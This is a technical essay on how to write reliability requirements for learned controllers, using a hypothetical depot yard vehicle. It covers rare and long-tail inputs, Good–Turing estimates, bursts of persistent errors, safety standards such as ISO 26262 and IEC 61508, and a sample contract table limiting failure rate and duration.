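Errors hidden in empty cells may have lowered the failure estimates that Zhao and colleagues report. On a set of artificial points in a square, cut into 62,500 cells, their method put the failure probability at 0.49 percent, while the network got 1.8 percent of the test set wrong. Both figures estimate the same quantity if the test set follows the profile. The gap was tenfold on a second set, with sparse data (0.83 against 8.0 percent), and small on a third, with dense data (0.52 against 0.79 percent). Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness, but hidden errors would produce the same pattern. The upper confidence bound in the first example, 0.4899 percent, is also suspiciously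 close to the estimate. It fits their formula only if the number they print as a variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88 percent.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so for images the team compressed two standard collections to 8 and 16 dimensions and tested only the most probable cells. For photographs of ten kinds of object, the estimate was 23 percent, higher than the test error of 8.5 percent, partly because small random changes to the images often fooled the network. Testing the most probable cells first leaves the rare inputs until last. Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping once the tested cells cover, say, 99 percent of the profile, and counting the rest as failures to be safe. The bound then cannot fall below 1 percent, 100 times the yard vehicle's allowance of one situation in 10,000.

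A longer version, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), samples neighbourhoods around images already collected. This makes the calculation feasible, but the estimate leaves out any kind of input missing from the collection. The paper applies the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a small ground robot that reads traffic signs.

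### Rare, unfamiliar, difficult or hostile

Engineers often call any input that a controller handles badly an "edge case". The term covers four different properties, and each can occur without the others.

A rare input has a low probability under the operational profile. An empty yard at noon is rare because it occurs only on public holidays, but the developer trained the vehicle in empty yards, and crossing one is easy.

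An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data, even if it is common in use. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included no scenes in rain or near roadworks, where yellow clothing is normal.

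A difficult input remains hard even when examples are plentiful, often because a small detail changes the right answer. Tech Brew (2026) gives the example of school buses, which robotaxis meet fairly often and still have trouble with. A car must stay stopped while the bus's stop sign is extended and ignore the same sign when it is folded back.

An adversarial input is one chosen to make the controller fail. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) reproduces photographs of a bus that a network recognised until researchers changed the pixels by amounts too small to see. If a saboteur put a pattern with the same effect on the depot gate, the vehicle would encounter it on every trip.

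| Input | Common in use? | Like the training data? | Easy to learn? | Chosen to cause failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty yard on a public holiday | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yellow clothing, absent from training | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| School bus | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Altered pattern on the gate | Yes | Yes, to the eye | Yes | Yes |

The failure integral covers the first three rows but not the last. If the network fails on one image in a billion within some cell, that image adds almost nothing to λ under random variation, but an attacker who finds it can present it every time. Training against attacks can also make the network perform worse in ordinary service. When Dong and colleagues trained their sign-reading robot to resist altered images, its average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss of this size can outweigh the gain in robustness.

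Koopman prefers to define an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not it is rare on the road. He adds that any mistake not due to an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. His definition is useful because it means a company can't excuse a failure as a freak event when local drivers see the same thing weekly. But the added claim leaves no category for inputs that are difficult even when well represented, and it implies that more examples would fix every mistake, which Koopman doubts later in the essay.

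### One situation in a thousand

Suppose that one new situation in 1,000 involves an end-on flatbed, and that the yard vehicle fails in 10 percent of these. In all other situations it fails once in ten million. Its 300,000 new situations a year then divide as follows:

| | Situations a year | Failure probability | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatbed | 300 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Everything else | 299,700 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.03 |

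The flatbeds account for 99.9 percent of the failures. Everything else causes one failure in about 33 years.

If the developer makes the vehicle ten times more reliable in ordinary situations, the total falls from 30.03 failures a year to 30.003, which is one fewer failure every 37 years. Halving the failure probability on flatbeds would prevent 15 failures a year.

If the share of flatbeds doubles to one situation in 500, the vehicle fails 60 times a year. With failures that last a minute on average, its downtime doubles to an hour and its availability falls from 99.99 to 99.98 percent. The owner has to know the share to predict the failure rate, but the share of a rare input is hard to measure. At the original share of one in 1,000, a month's log of 25,000 situations should contain about 25 flatbeds, but chance alone could easily make it 15 or 35, and the predicted failure rate would then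 be wrong by 40 percent.

A tester who happens to choose a yard without flatbeds would measure one failure in ten million situations and overestimate the vehicle's reliability a thousandfold, even if the test were otherwise correct, with independent situations and a very large sample.

### Why learning leaves the errors there

A model has fewer examples of a rare class to learn from. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) measured how this affects accuracy in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, using photographs of 1,000 kinds of object with 5 to 1,280 training images each. The test set had equal numbers of every kind. A conventionally trained network was right 41 percent of the time on kinds with more than 100 training images and 0.4 percent on kinds with fewer than 20. A training method designed for rare classes raised accuracy on the rarest kinds to 18.5 percent without lowering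 it on the most common ones, so the shortage of examples was only part of the cause.

The way training works also helps explain why errors concentrate on rare inputs. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded answers, not how many failures they cause. If a human driver passed a parked trailer on the left when the right would have been just as good, a model that correctly gives each side a probability of one half still has a loss on that example. Such ordinary examples are so numerous that their total loss can far exceed that of a few flatbeds, even though flatbeds cause 99.9 percent of the yard vehicle's failures.

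*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives a mathematical account. Training estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, by averaging over examples. In the paper's model, only a share ρ of the examples contains information about safety, and the rest contribute noise that averages to zero. The ordinary average and one with this noise set to zero both point in the right direction on average, but the variance of the ordinary one is at least 1/ρ times as large. If flatbeds are the only informative examples, ρ is 1/1,000, and the developer needs at least 1,000 times as much data for the same precision. For crashes and near misses on public roads, Liu and Feng suggest a ρ of around one in a million.

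The factor of 1/ρ depends on ordinary examples changing the weights about as much as critical ones do. Liu and Feng consider this realistic mainly at the start of training. Once a model has mastered an ordinary example, that example may hardly change the weights, and the curse is then weaker. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) describes the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which matches the theorem only if one measures rarity in orders of magnitude.

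Two executives at the driver-assistance company Mobileye have an argument for why the noise might persist. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyse a small network in which 90 percent of the examples are common and have two equally correct answers. Even after the network has learned these perfectly, each new one pushes the weights towards whichever answer the record happens to contain. The pushes cancel on average, but they accumulate like a random walk, so after T training steps the noise is proportional to √T. A rare class with probability p pushes consistently in one direction, and its signal is proportional to pT. The ratio of signal to noise is about

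p · √(T · d)

where d is the number of input dimensions. For the network to learn the class, this ratio has to reach about one, which takes at least 1/(d · p²) steps. A class that is ten times rarer needs 100 times as many steps. Since it appears in one tenth as many of them, the network must also see ten times as many examples of it.

Real driving has many rare classes. If the r-th most common class has probability proportional to r^(−β), the number of steps needed to learn them depends steeply on β. When β is 2, halving the probability of meeting a class the network hasn't learned takes 16 times as many steps. When β is 1.25, so that rare classes make up more of the total probability, it takes about 1,000 times as many.

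Mobileye sells an alternative to the training method that the essay criticises, and the essay offers a derivation rather than measurements of driving. It also overstates its main example. Citing the "Chinchilla" scaling law, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that language models' error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below 0.1, so a hundredfold improvement takes 10²⁰ times as much data. But Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who published that law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted an exponent of about 0.28 to the part of the loss that more data can remove. With that exponent, a hundredfold improvement would still take about 14 million times as much data.

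### How long is the tail?

So far the yard has had one rare class of input, which the developer could find and fix. Koopman's heavy-tail argument is about roads, where there are so many rare classes that nobody can encounter them all. The tail in that argument describes how often situations occur, not how long failures last.

Koopman imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and a developer who tests it for a billion miles, fixing everything that goes wrong. In one case there are 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs every 100 million miles. The developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the other case there are 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs every 100 billion miles. The developer again sees about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are different, so 99 percent of the kinds remain unfixed. After a billion miles of testing and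 1,000 successful repairs, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

The developer can tell which world a car is in from the number of repeated surprises in its log, but not from its initial failure rate, which is the same for both cars. Almost all the surprises are repeats in the first world, and almost none are in the second.

The Good–Turing estimate turns this observation into a number. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort the N situations in a log into kinds, and let N₁ be the number of kinds that occur exactly once. The probability that the next situation is of a kind not yet in the log is then roughly

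N₁ / N

This is because if any given situation in the log had come last, it would have been new only if no other situation in the log was of the same kind. That is true of N₁ of the N situations.

Suppose the depot's owner has somebody sort 20,000 situations, a little under a month's work for the vehicle:

| How often the kind occurs | Kinds | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 8 | 8 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 |
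| Three times or more | 70 | 19,986 |

The estimate is 8/20,000, or 0.04 percent. Over a year of 300,000 situations, about 120 would be of kinds missing from the log. If the vehicle fails in 10 percent of those, they cause 12 of the 30 failures it is allowed. The estimate is rough because it depends on only eight situations, and the true figure could be almost twice as high. For the surprises on Koopman's roads, the same calculation puts the probability that the next surprise is new near zero in the first world and at about 99 percent in the second.

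The estimate depends on how kinds of situation are defined. If every new shadow makes a new kind, N₁ equals N and the estimate is useless. If all trailers are one kind, the flatbed isn't counted separately. The estimate also requires situations to be independent draws from a profile that stays the same. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025. Counting each car separately would make this single event look like a situation that the company had met hundreds of times.

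Koopman's two worlds are hypothetical, and in his 2018 slides he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He is more confident in a later essay, where he adds that ordinary things can combine in endless ways. For example, a person resting a hand on a stop sign's pole and a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole involve the same three objects, but only the road worker might turn the sign around to show "slow". Such combinations make a long tail plausible, though a controller that has learned the parts might handle many combinations it has never encountered. The number of unseen kinds of input is therefore a poor measure of danger without the controller's failure rate on them.

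### Whether more data shortens the tail

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that models improve with scale both at predicting recorded traffic and at driving in a closed loop, where their own actions affect what happens next. As the computing budget grows, the best results come from increasing the size of the model 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. These findings give some support to the obvious reply to Koopman, that a larger model with more data will generalise from what it has learned about trailers to a flatbed it has not seen. However, they measure overall performance, and the yard vehicle shows that overall performance can change a lot without affecting the failures that matter.

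Which data the developer adds matters more. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. The Mobileye analysis implies the same. Its p is a class's share of the training data, which the developer controls, and raising that share from one example in 1,000 to one in 100 cuts the required steps a hundredfold. Liu and Feng likewise suggest training only on the critical events, and they advise including near misses because a model trained only on crashes never learns how to avoid them.

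This remedy requires finding the rare scenarios first, which is itself a problem of detecting rare events. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* notes that it is hard to find most of them without also collecting a lot of irrelevant material. Developers can't collect extra examples of scenarios nobody has thought of, although a simulator may help to discover some.

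Retraining may fail to fix errors even in a known and common situation. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one model turns sensor data into driving decisions, makes it hard to work out which examples would correct a faulty behavior. This single case does not show that retraining usually fails.

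Koopman also argues that the industry has conceded the point in practice, because robotaxi companies employ remote assistants for situations the cars cannot handle. He thinks cars that can manage the tail alone are easily a decade away, if they are possible at all. The use of remote assistants shows that the tail still exists, but not how fast it is shrinking. Measuring that would require the rate of help requests per mile, broken down by type and tracked over several software versions. A Good–Turing-type estimate for each version would do more to settle the argument than either side's examples have. To request help, a car must also detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and Koopman warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in such situations.

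### A comparison with language-model agents

Tests of language-model agents provide a rough check on whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to agents. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fit a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time people took. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve passes through 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80 percent.

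Suppose an agent fails at the same constant rate r per minute of task length on every task. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−rt). The 80 percent horizon is then 0.223/r and the 50 percent horizon is 0.693/r, so their ratio is 0.32 for any r.

METR measured lower ratios in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. METR attributed the wide gap for Opus 4.5 to its relative success on longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

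Failures concentrated in certain tasks would produce a low ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon. If half of all tasks fail at ten times the rate of the other half, the error-prone half causes most of the early failures and shortens the 80 percent horizon, while the easier half keeps the 50 percent horizon from shrinking as much. The ratio is then 0.24, and any mixture of constant failure rates gives a ratio below 0.32.

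But a low ratio has other possible causes. The time a person needs is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an agent, and errors in that measure flatten the curve. An agent may also make most of its mistakes early in a task, or notice and repair them later, so its failure rate would fall with time even if all tasks were alike. The ratio also depends on METR's choice of curve, because the curve's steepness alone fixes the distance between the two horizons. So the ratios are evidence against one constant failure rate for all tasks, but they don't establish that failures are concentrated in particular tasks or identify which ones. Repeated attempts at the same tasks are a more direct test, because they can distinguish an agent that always completes half of its tasks and never completes the others from one with the same average that succeeds half the time at every task.

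METR's own caveats limit the comparison further. Its test set contained few long tasks, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR has since revised its tasks and estimates, and regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. It also chose tasks that a program can score, which tend to be tidier than real work. The tasks are not a sample from any user's operational profile, so an agent that completes 80 percent of them may fail much more or less often in actual use.

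## Writing a requirement that limits both rate and duration

A requirement for the yard vehicle has to limit both how often it fails and how long each failure lasts. The second limit comes from the tolerated duration, which depends more on the process than on the controller.

### How long the process can bear bad control

A vehicle that pushes a trailer backwards is unstable. Any small angle between the two grows unless the controller keeps correcting it, and eventually the trailer jackknifes. Suppose that an uncorrected angle grows by 10 percent at every decision step. After n steps, an initial angle x₀ has become

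xₙ = x₀ · 1.1ⁿ

If the angle is 2 degrees when control fails, it reaches 9.2 degrees after 16 steps and 10.1 degrees after 17. With a safe limit of 10 degrees, the vehicle can therefore tolerate 16 steps without control, or 1.6 seconds at 10 decisions a second.

The number of steps is ln(margin) / ln(growth per step), rounded down. Because of the logarithm, a larger margin adds little time. Doubling the margin from fivefold to tenfold raises the number of steps from 16 to 24. Doubling the growth from 10 to 20 percent per step, with the margin still fivefold, cuts it to eight.

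This calculation assumes the controller does nothing, but in a silent failure it keeps steering, possibly the wrong way. If each wrong decision also adds 0.4 degrees, the angle passes the limit on the ninth step and the tolerated duration falls to 0.8 seconds.

On the road, how long an error can be tolerated depends on the situation and the type of error. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines a car following another on a highway. When the car lost track of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, it braked late, and 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after perception had recovered, because the controller treated the vehicle ahead as a newly detected object.

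False alarms can last longer before they cause harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of German highway traffic to work out when braking for a non-existent object would cause a crash. The false alarm had to keep the car braking hard for more than a second. A one-second alarm led to a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away at 130 km/h.

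Many perception errors have little effect on driving. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, scored errors by how much speed the car would lose or how hard it would have to brake or swerve. On two public driving datasets, 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below their chosen thresholds. They say the scores help find important errors but cannot replace tests in which the car's actions affect what happens next.

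### The burst calculation

Two controllers might each make one wrong decision in 1,000, or 36 an hour on average. For the reversing trailer, 17 wrong decisions in a row are too many.

The first controller's errors are independent, so the probability that 17 particular decisions are all wrong is 0.001¹⁷, or 10⁻⁵¹. With 36,000 decisions an hour, the expected number of such bursts is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ an hour, so in practice they never happen.

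After the second controller makes a wrong decision, its next one is also wrong with probability 0.95, so a burst lasts 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 decisions on average. The controller still makes 36 wrong decisions an hour, so it has 36 / 20 = 1.8 bursts an hour. A burst reaches 17 decisions if 16 more errors follow the first, which has probability 0.95¹⁶, or 0.44. The controller therefore has 1.8 × 0.44 = 0.8 harmful bursts an hour, or about 4,000 in a working year.

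The same calculation works for other degrees of persistence:

| Probability that an error persists | Bursts an hour | Mean length | Bursts of 17 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 36 | 0.1 seconds | Never in practice |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.2 seconds | 1.4 a year |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.5 seconds | 0.2 an hour |
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 2 seconds | 0.8 an hour |
| 0.99 | 0.36 | 10 seconds | 0.3 an hour |

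All five controllers are right 99.9 percent of the time. The number of harmful bursts peaks at a persistence of 16/17, or about 0.94. Above that, bursts are longer but fewer, so an engineer cannot find the worst case by assuming the greatest possible persistence.

### Evidence that errors persist

The evidence for persistence is indirect. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes models that predict a sensor's error from its error one step earlier. Developers calculate these errors by comparing real sensor data with the true positions of objects. The previous error would not improve the predictions if errors were independent, but the existence of such models does not show whether persistence is 0.5 or 0.95. Measuring it requires labeling video frame by frame and counting how long each missed object stays missed.

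Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to test the effects of persistent errors. They replaced the perception system of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with an artificial one that, like the second controller, switched at random between two states: reporting the vehicle ahead and missing it. They varied the share of time it reported the vehicle and the average time it spent in each state, up to 10 seconds. The length of the gaps in detection affected collisions more than the frequency of detection did. They chose these error patterns themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how persistent real errors are.

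Persistent errors can also undermine a requirement that appears safe. In Pai's example, an aircraft examines 12 images as it approaches a no-entry sign and raises an alert if it finds the sign in at least six. Pai requires the model to miss the sign in no more than 10 percent of images. If the misses are independent, the system fails to confirm about one sign in 20,000, well within the safety objective of one in 5,000.

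But successive images of a sign are very similar. If the model always missed either all 12 images or none, the system would overlook one sign in ten, 500 times the objective. Much less correlation is enough to break the requirement. If the model misses all 12 images on just one approach in 5,000, perhaps because of low sun, those approaches alone account for every overlooked sign the objective allows, yet they raise the miss rate per image by only about 0.02 percentage points.

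Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He defends assuming independence as a way to derive the requirements, but says that testers must use correlated data to check them. This works only if they check whole approaches, because a detector can meet the per-image limit and still violate the objective.

*The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception, proposes a formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors in terms of errors in single frames. Its example is a left turn in front of an oncoming car. One wrong position estimate for the oncoming car does little harm, but several in a row give the wrong speed. The formula can differ between conditions because rain, for instance, may disturb many frames in a row.

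### Existing limits on duration

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles' electronics, uses the fault tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. The safety mechanism must both detect the fault and react to it within this interval. If the reversing vehicle needs 0.8 seconds to stop, its safety mechanism has at most another 0.8 seconds to detect the fault. For a learned controller, it is better to start the interval at the first wrong decision, because the fault itself has been in the weights since training.

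3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards, defines a survival time in TS 22.104, its specification for wireless links to industrial machines. The survival time is how long an application can continue without an expected message, and the link counts as unavailable only when a gap lasts longer than that. With a survival time of 1.6 seconds and wrong decisions treated as missing messages, the first controller's availability rises from 99.9 percent to practically 100 percent, while the second's rises only to 99.96 percent. But a network can't detect a wrong decision by itself as it can a missing message, because a wrong decision arrives on time and looks like any other.

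**Weakly hard constraints.** Designers of control software face a similar problem when computations finish late. *Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (Bernat, Burns and Llamosí, 2001) defines four constraints for systems that can tolerate some missed deadlines. The most widely used allows at most m misses in any K consecutive deadlines. Another limits the number of consecutive misses. The other two require a minimum number of met deadlines in every window, either in total or in a row.

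For the trailer, a limit of 16 consecutive errors is too weak because it would allow 16 wrong decisions, one right one and then 16 more wrong ones. If a right decision reduces the angle by 10 percent, the second run starts at 8.3 degrees, and the angle passes 10 degrees after two more errors. A limit of five errors in any 50 decisions prevents this by requiring at least 45 right decisions in every window.

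Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, calculate how many consecutive missed deadlines a linear system can tolerate. They represent each permitted run of misses, together with the successful computation that ends it, as a matrix. They bound the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If this radius is below 1, deviations die out whatever the order of the runs.

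In one example from Maggio and colleagues, the deviation grows by 10.5 percent a step, almost the same rate as the trailer's. Yet they could guarantee stability for only zero to five consecutive misses, compared with 16 steps for the trailer. Their guarantee covers repeated bursts with as little as one successful computation in between, whereas the trailer calculation covers a single burst.

The range from zero to five depends on how the system handles a miss. With the actuator holding its last command, the system did best when the software discarded late computations and worst when it queued them. This ranking can change with the process being controlled. For an electric steering motor that is stable without control, discarding late computations and sending a command of zero was safe for any number of misses. If the software instead let a late computation finish, and so acted on old measurements,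 the motor stayed stable through up to 17 consecutive misses, but 18 could make it unstable. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) extends the analysis to other combinations of constraints.

A system can be stable and still perform badly. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, therefore add a fifth constraint, which requires a minimum number of successful computations after every burst of misses. They measure how far performance falls during the burst and how long it takes to return to normal. They also cite an industrial survey in which practitioners reported interruptions of more than ten control periods. Across 133 models of industrial processes, the command the actuator used during a burst affected performance much more than how the software handled the late computation.

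All these results concern late commands. They apply to a learned controller's wrong commands only if those commands do no more harm than holding the last command or sending zero. The 0.4-degree example shows how much more harm an actively wrong controller can do.

**Recoverability and durability.** Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, also specify the time between failures. STL, or signal temporal logic, is a formal language for stating what must be true of a measured signal and when. For a condition φ, such as "the trailer angle is below 5 degrees", their formula is

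¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

The requirement allows the condition φ to be false for at most time α, after which φ must stay true for at least time β. Chen and colleagues call the first property recoverability and the second durability.

Suppose that α is 16 steps and β is 600, and that the angle exceeds 5 degrees for 10 steps and then stays below 5 degrees for 400. The vehicle has recovered 6 steps early, but it has stayed recovered for 200 fewer steps than required. The method records this as the pair (6, −200), which gives an engineer more information than "fail" would. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses such pairs to choose between control strategies.

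A safety formula requires φ to hold at all times, so it forbids even a brief lapse. A stability formula requires the system to begin, within time α, a period of length β in which φ holds. A system can satisfy the stability formula even if it recovers briefly and fails again, as long as a later recovery begins within α and lasts for β. The formula of Chen and colleagues applies both time requirements to the first recovery.

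To cover every failure, they suggest requiring their formula to hold at all times. Taken literally, this is too strict, because the formula is false just before any new failure, when φ is true but will not stay true for β. This happens no matter how long φ has already been true. A contract should apply the formula only at the moments when φ becomes false.

Weakly hard constraints and these formulas are either met or broken. Nobody can promise that a learned controller will never break one, so a requirement also needs a limit on how often that may happen.

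### Existing limits on rate

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The levels limit dangerous failures per hour for systems that control a hazard continuously or act often, and the average probability of failure on demand for systems that act less than once a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand | Mean time between failures for one yard vehicle at the upper limit |
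|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 20 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 200 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 2,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 years |

If every burst of 17 wrong decisions is dangerous, the controller with persistent errors exceeds the upper limit of level 1 by a factor of about 80,000. The controller with independent errors is far better than level 4 requires, although both controllers make the same number of wrong decisions. The levels are therefore useful only after someone has defined a dangerous failure, and the definition must include a tolerated duration.

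The on-demand column does account for how long a failure lasts. Suppose a hidden defect disables an emergency stop once in a million hours on average, and a technician tests the stop once a year. A defect then stays hidden for about 4,380 hours on average, so the probability that the stop is out of order when needed is about 0.0044, which is within level 2. Testing twice as often halves that probability. This approach does not work for a fault in a trained model, because the fault is there from the first day and an ordinary functional test will probably miss it.

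IEC 61508's calculations cover random hardware failures. For design faults, including those in software, the standard prescribes increasingly strict development methods instead.

Companies that run online services usually set a service-level objective, such as a 99.99 percent success rate over a month, and call the failures it allows the error budget. Google popularised the practice of halting new releases when a service has used up its budget, reasoning that changes cause many outages. A learned controller may need the opposite response. If failures involving flatbeds use up the yard vehicle's 30-minute budget, freezing its software preserves the fault. The owner should keep the vehicle away from flatbeds until the developer has a better version.

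An error budget, like an availability figure, counts every minute of downtime equally. But an owner can set separate budgets for failures of different lengths, which comes close to the requirement the yard vehicle needs.

### What the standards ask of learned components

None of the main standards gives a maximum failure rate for a learned component. ISO 26262 has numerical targets, the strictest being fewer than one failure in 100 million hours, but they apply to random hardware failures.

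ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions work as built but are not good enough. According to Burton, it requires developers to set quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal, along with validation targets that show whether the vehicle meets them. The developer chooses the numbers. Burton adds that requirements for a learned component can limit successive errors as well as the average error rate, and can specify that errors be spread evenly over classes of input. The limit on successive errors addresses bursts, and the even spread addresses rare inputs.

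Oboril and colleagues show how a developer might choose such a number. They take one severe accident in 100,000 hours as the human average and aim to do at least ten times better, which allows at most one collision in a million hours. They then multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. For highway driving, they conclude that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵.

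Multiplying the two averages to get a collision rate assumes that errors are independent of danger, but rare inputs can violate this assumption. If the yard vehicle fails to see a flatbed in its path, the flatbed is both the cause of the error and the obstacle the vehicle will hit. The multiplication would then underestimate the collision rate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, manage the training data accordingly, and argue that the result is safe enough. It sets no general failure rate either. It is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses before a subject is ready for a full standard, and is due for review after three years, at the end of 2027.

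UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products. According to the National Academies, its main requirement is a safety case, in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. The developer chooses the target failure rate but has to justify it.

In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on the severity of the consequences. A failure that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai notes that the European regulator's 2024 guidance on machine learning does not explain how to turn such an objective into a requirement for a model. When Pai wrote in 2025, a committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was working on guidance for learned components but had not published it.

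A buyer can therefore ask for compliance with all these standards and still have to negotiate every number.

### A requirement for the yard vehicle

The requirement below covers one vehicle working 5,000 hours a year and a fleet of 100 vehicles that run the same controller. Its last column applies to listed classes of input, such as flatbeds, people on foot and emergency vehicles.

| Down state | Length | Most per vehicle per year | Most per fleet per year | Most in any listed class |
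|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | Up to 1.6 seconds | 30 | 3,000 | 1 situation in 100 |
| Silent failure | 1.6 seconds to 1 hour | 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Safe stop | Up to 12 seconds | 25 | 2,500 | 1 in 50 |
| Safe stop | 12 seconds to 2.5 minutes | 4 | 400 | 1 in 300 |
| Safe stop | 2.5 to 10 minutes | 1 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Safe stop | 10 minutes to 2 hours | 0.03 | 3 | 1 in 30,000 |
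| Withdrawal | Up to a week | 0.1 | 10 | Not applicable |

The developer must show with 95 percent confidence that the vehicle meets each limit. The limits are long-run averages, so a single year can exceed them by chance, especially in the rows for long failures.

If every failure other than a withdrawal lasted as long as its row allows, the vehicle would be down for 30 minutes a year, which is exactly its allowance. The earlier budget also totaled 30 minutes, but it used average durations and left out silent failures. To make room for silent failures, a yard worker now has to reach a stopped vehicle within ten minutes, instead of in an average of 15. Somebody also has to check every vehicle once an hour, because nothing else limits how long a silent failure can last.

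The limit for long silent failures is one per 500,000 hours, which falls within integrity level 1. The controller with persistent errors would have such failures at about 400,000 times that rate.

Withdrawals need a separate allowance. One week-long withdrawal every ten years causes an average of 9.6 working hours of downtime a year and reduces availability to 99.8 percent. The contract should therefore specify availability both with and without withdrawals.

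The limits for input classes are probabilities per situation because the owner, not the developer, decides how many flatbeds enter the yard. This makes the developer responsible for how well the vehicle handles a flatbed and the owner responsible for how often it meets one. The class limits also prevent good performance in ordinary situations from hiding poor performance in rare ones.

Some places, such as the yard's fire lane, need their own tolerated duration. There, the contract should treat any stop of more than 15 seconds as a long silent failure, even if the vehicle has reported the stop.

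The fleet column mostly multiplies the vehicle limits by 100, but this is not enough for withdrawals. Ten separate withdrawals a year and one withdrawal of all 100 vehicles every ten years both average ten vehicles a year, but the second leaves the depot with no vehicles for a week. The contract also needs a limit on how many vehicles one cause may disable at once, such as five vehicles no more than once in ten years.

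A tester could object that nobody can verify such a detailed table. With ten listed classes, it has 60 class limits plus seven for each vehicle. If a vehicle narrowly missed all 67, separate tests at 95 percent confidence would still wrongly pass about three. Some limits are also far beyond any practical test. The requirement allows one long silent failure per 100,000 flatbeds, and a vehicle that encounters 300 a year would need 333 years to encounter that many.

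The objection holds for the rarest events, but a coarser requirement would not make them easier to measure. The fifty-hour vehicle would meet a single availability requirement for decades, while the detailed table at least shows which limits lack evidence. Other rows are easy to check. For example, a fleet at its limit has 48 brief safe stops a week, so a few weeks of records would reveal a large excess.

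The owner can also shorten the table by combining classes of input, unless they would respond differently to failures in each class, for example by banning flatbeds but slowing down near people. If five of the remaining limits concern serious harm, testing each at 99 percent confidence keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of them at or below 5 percent.

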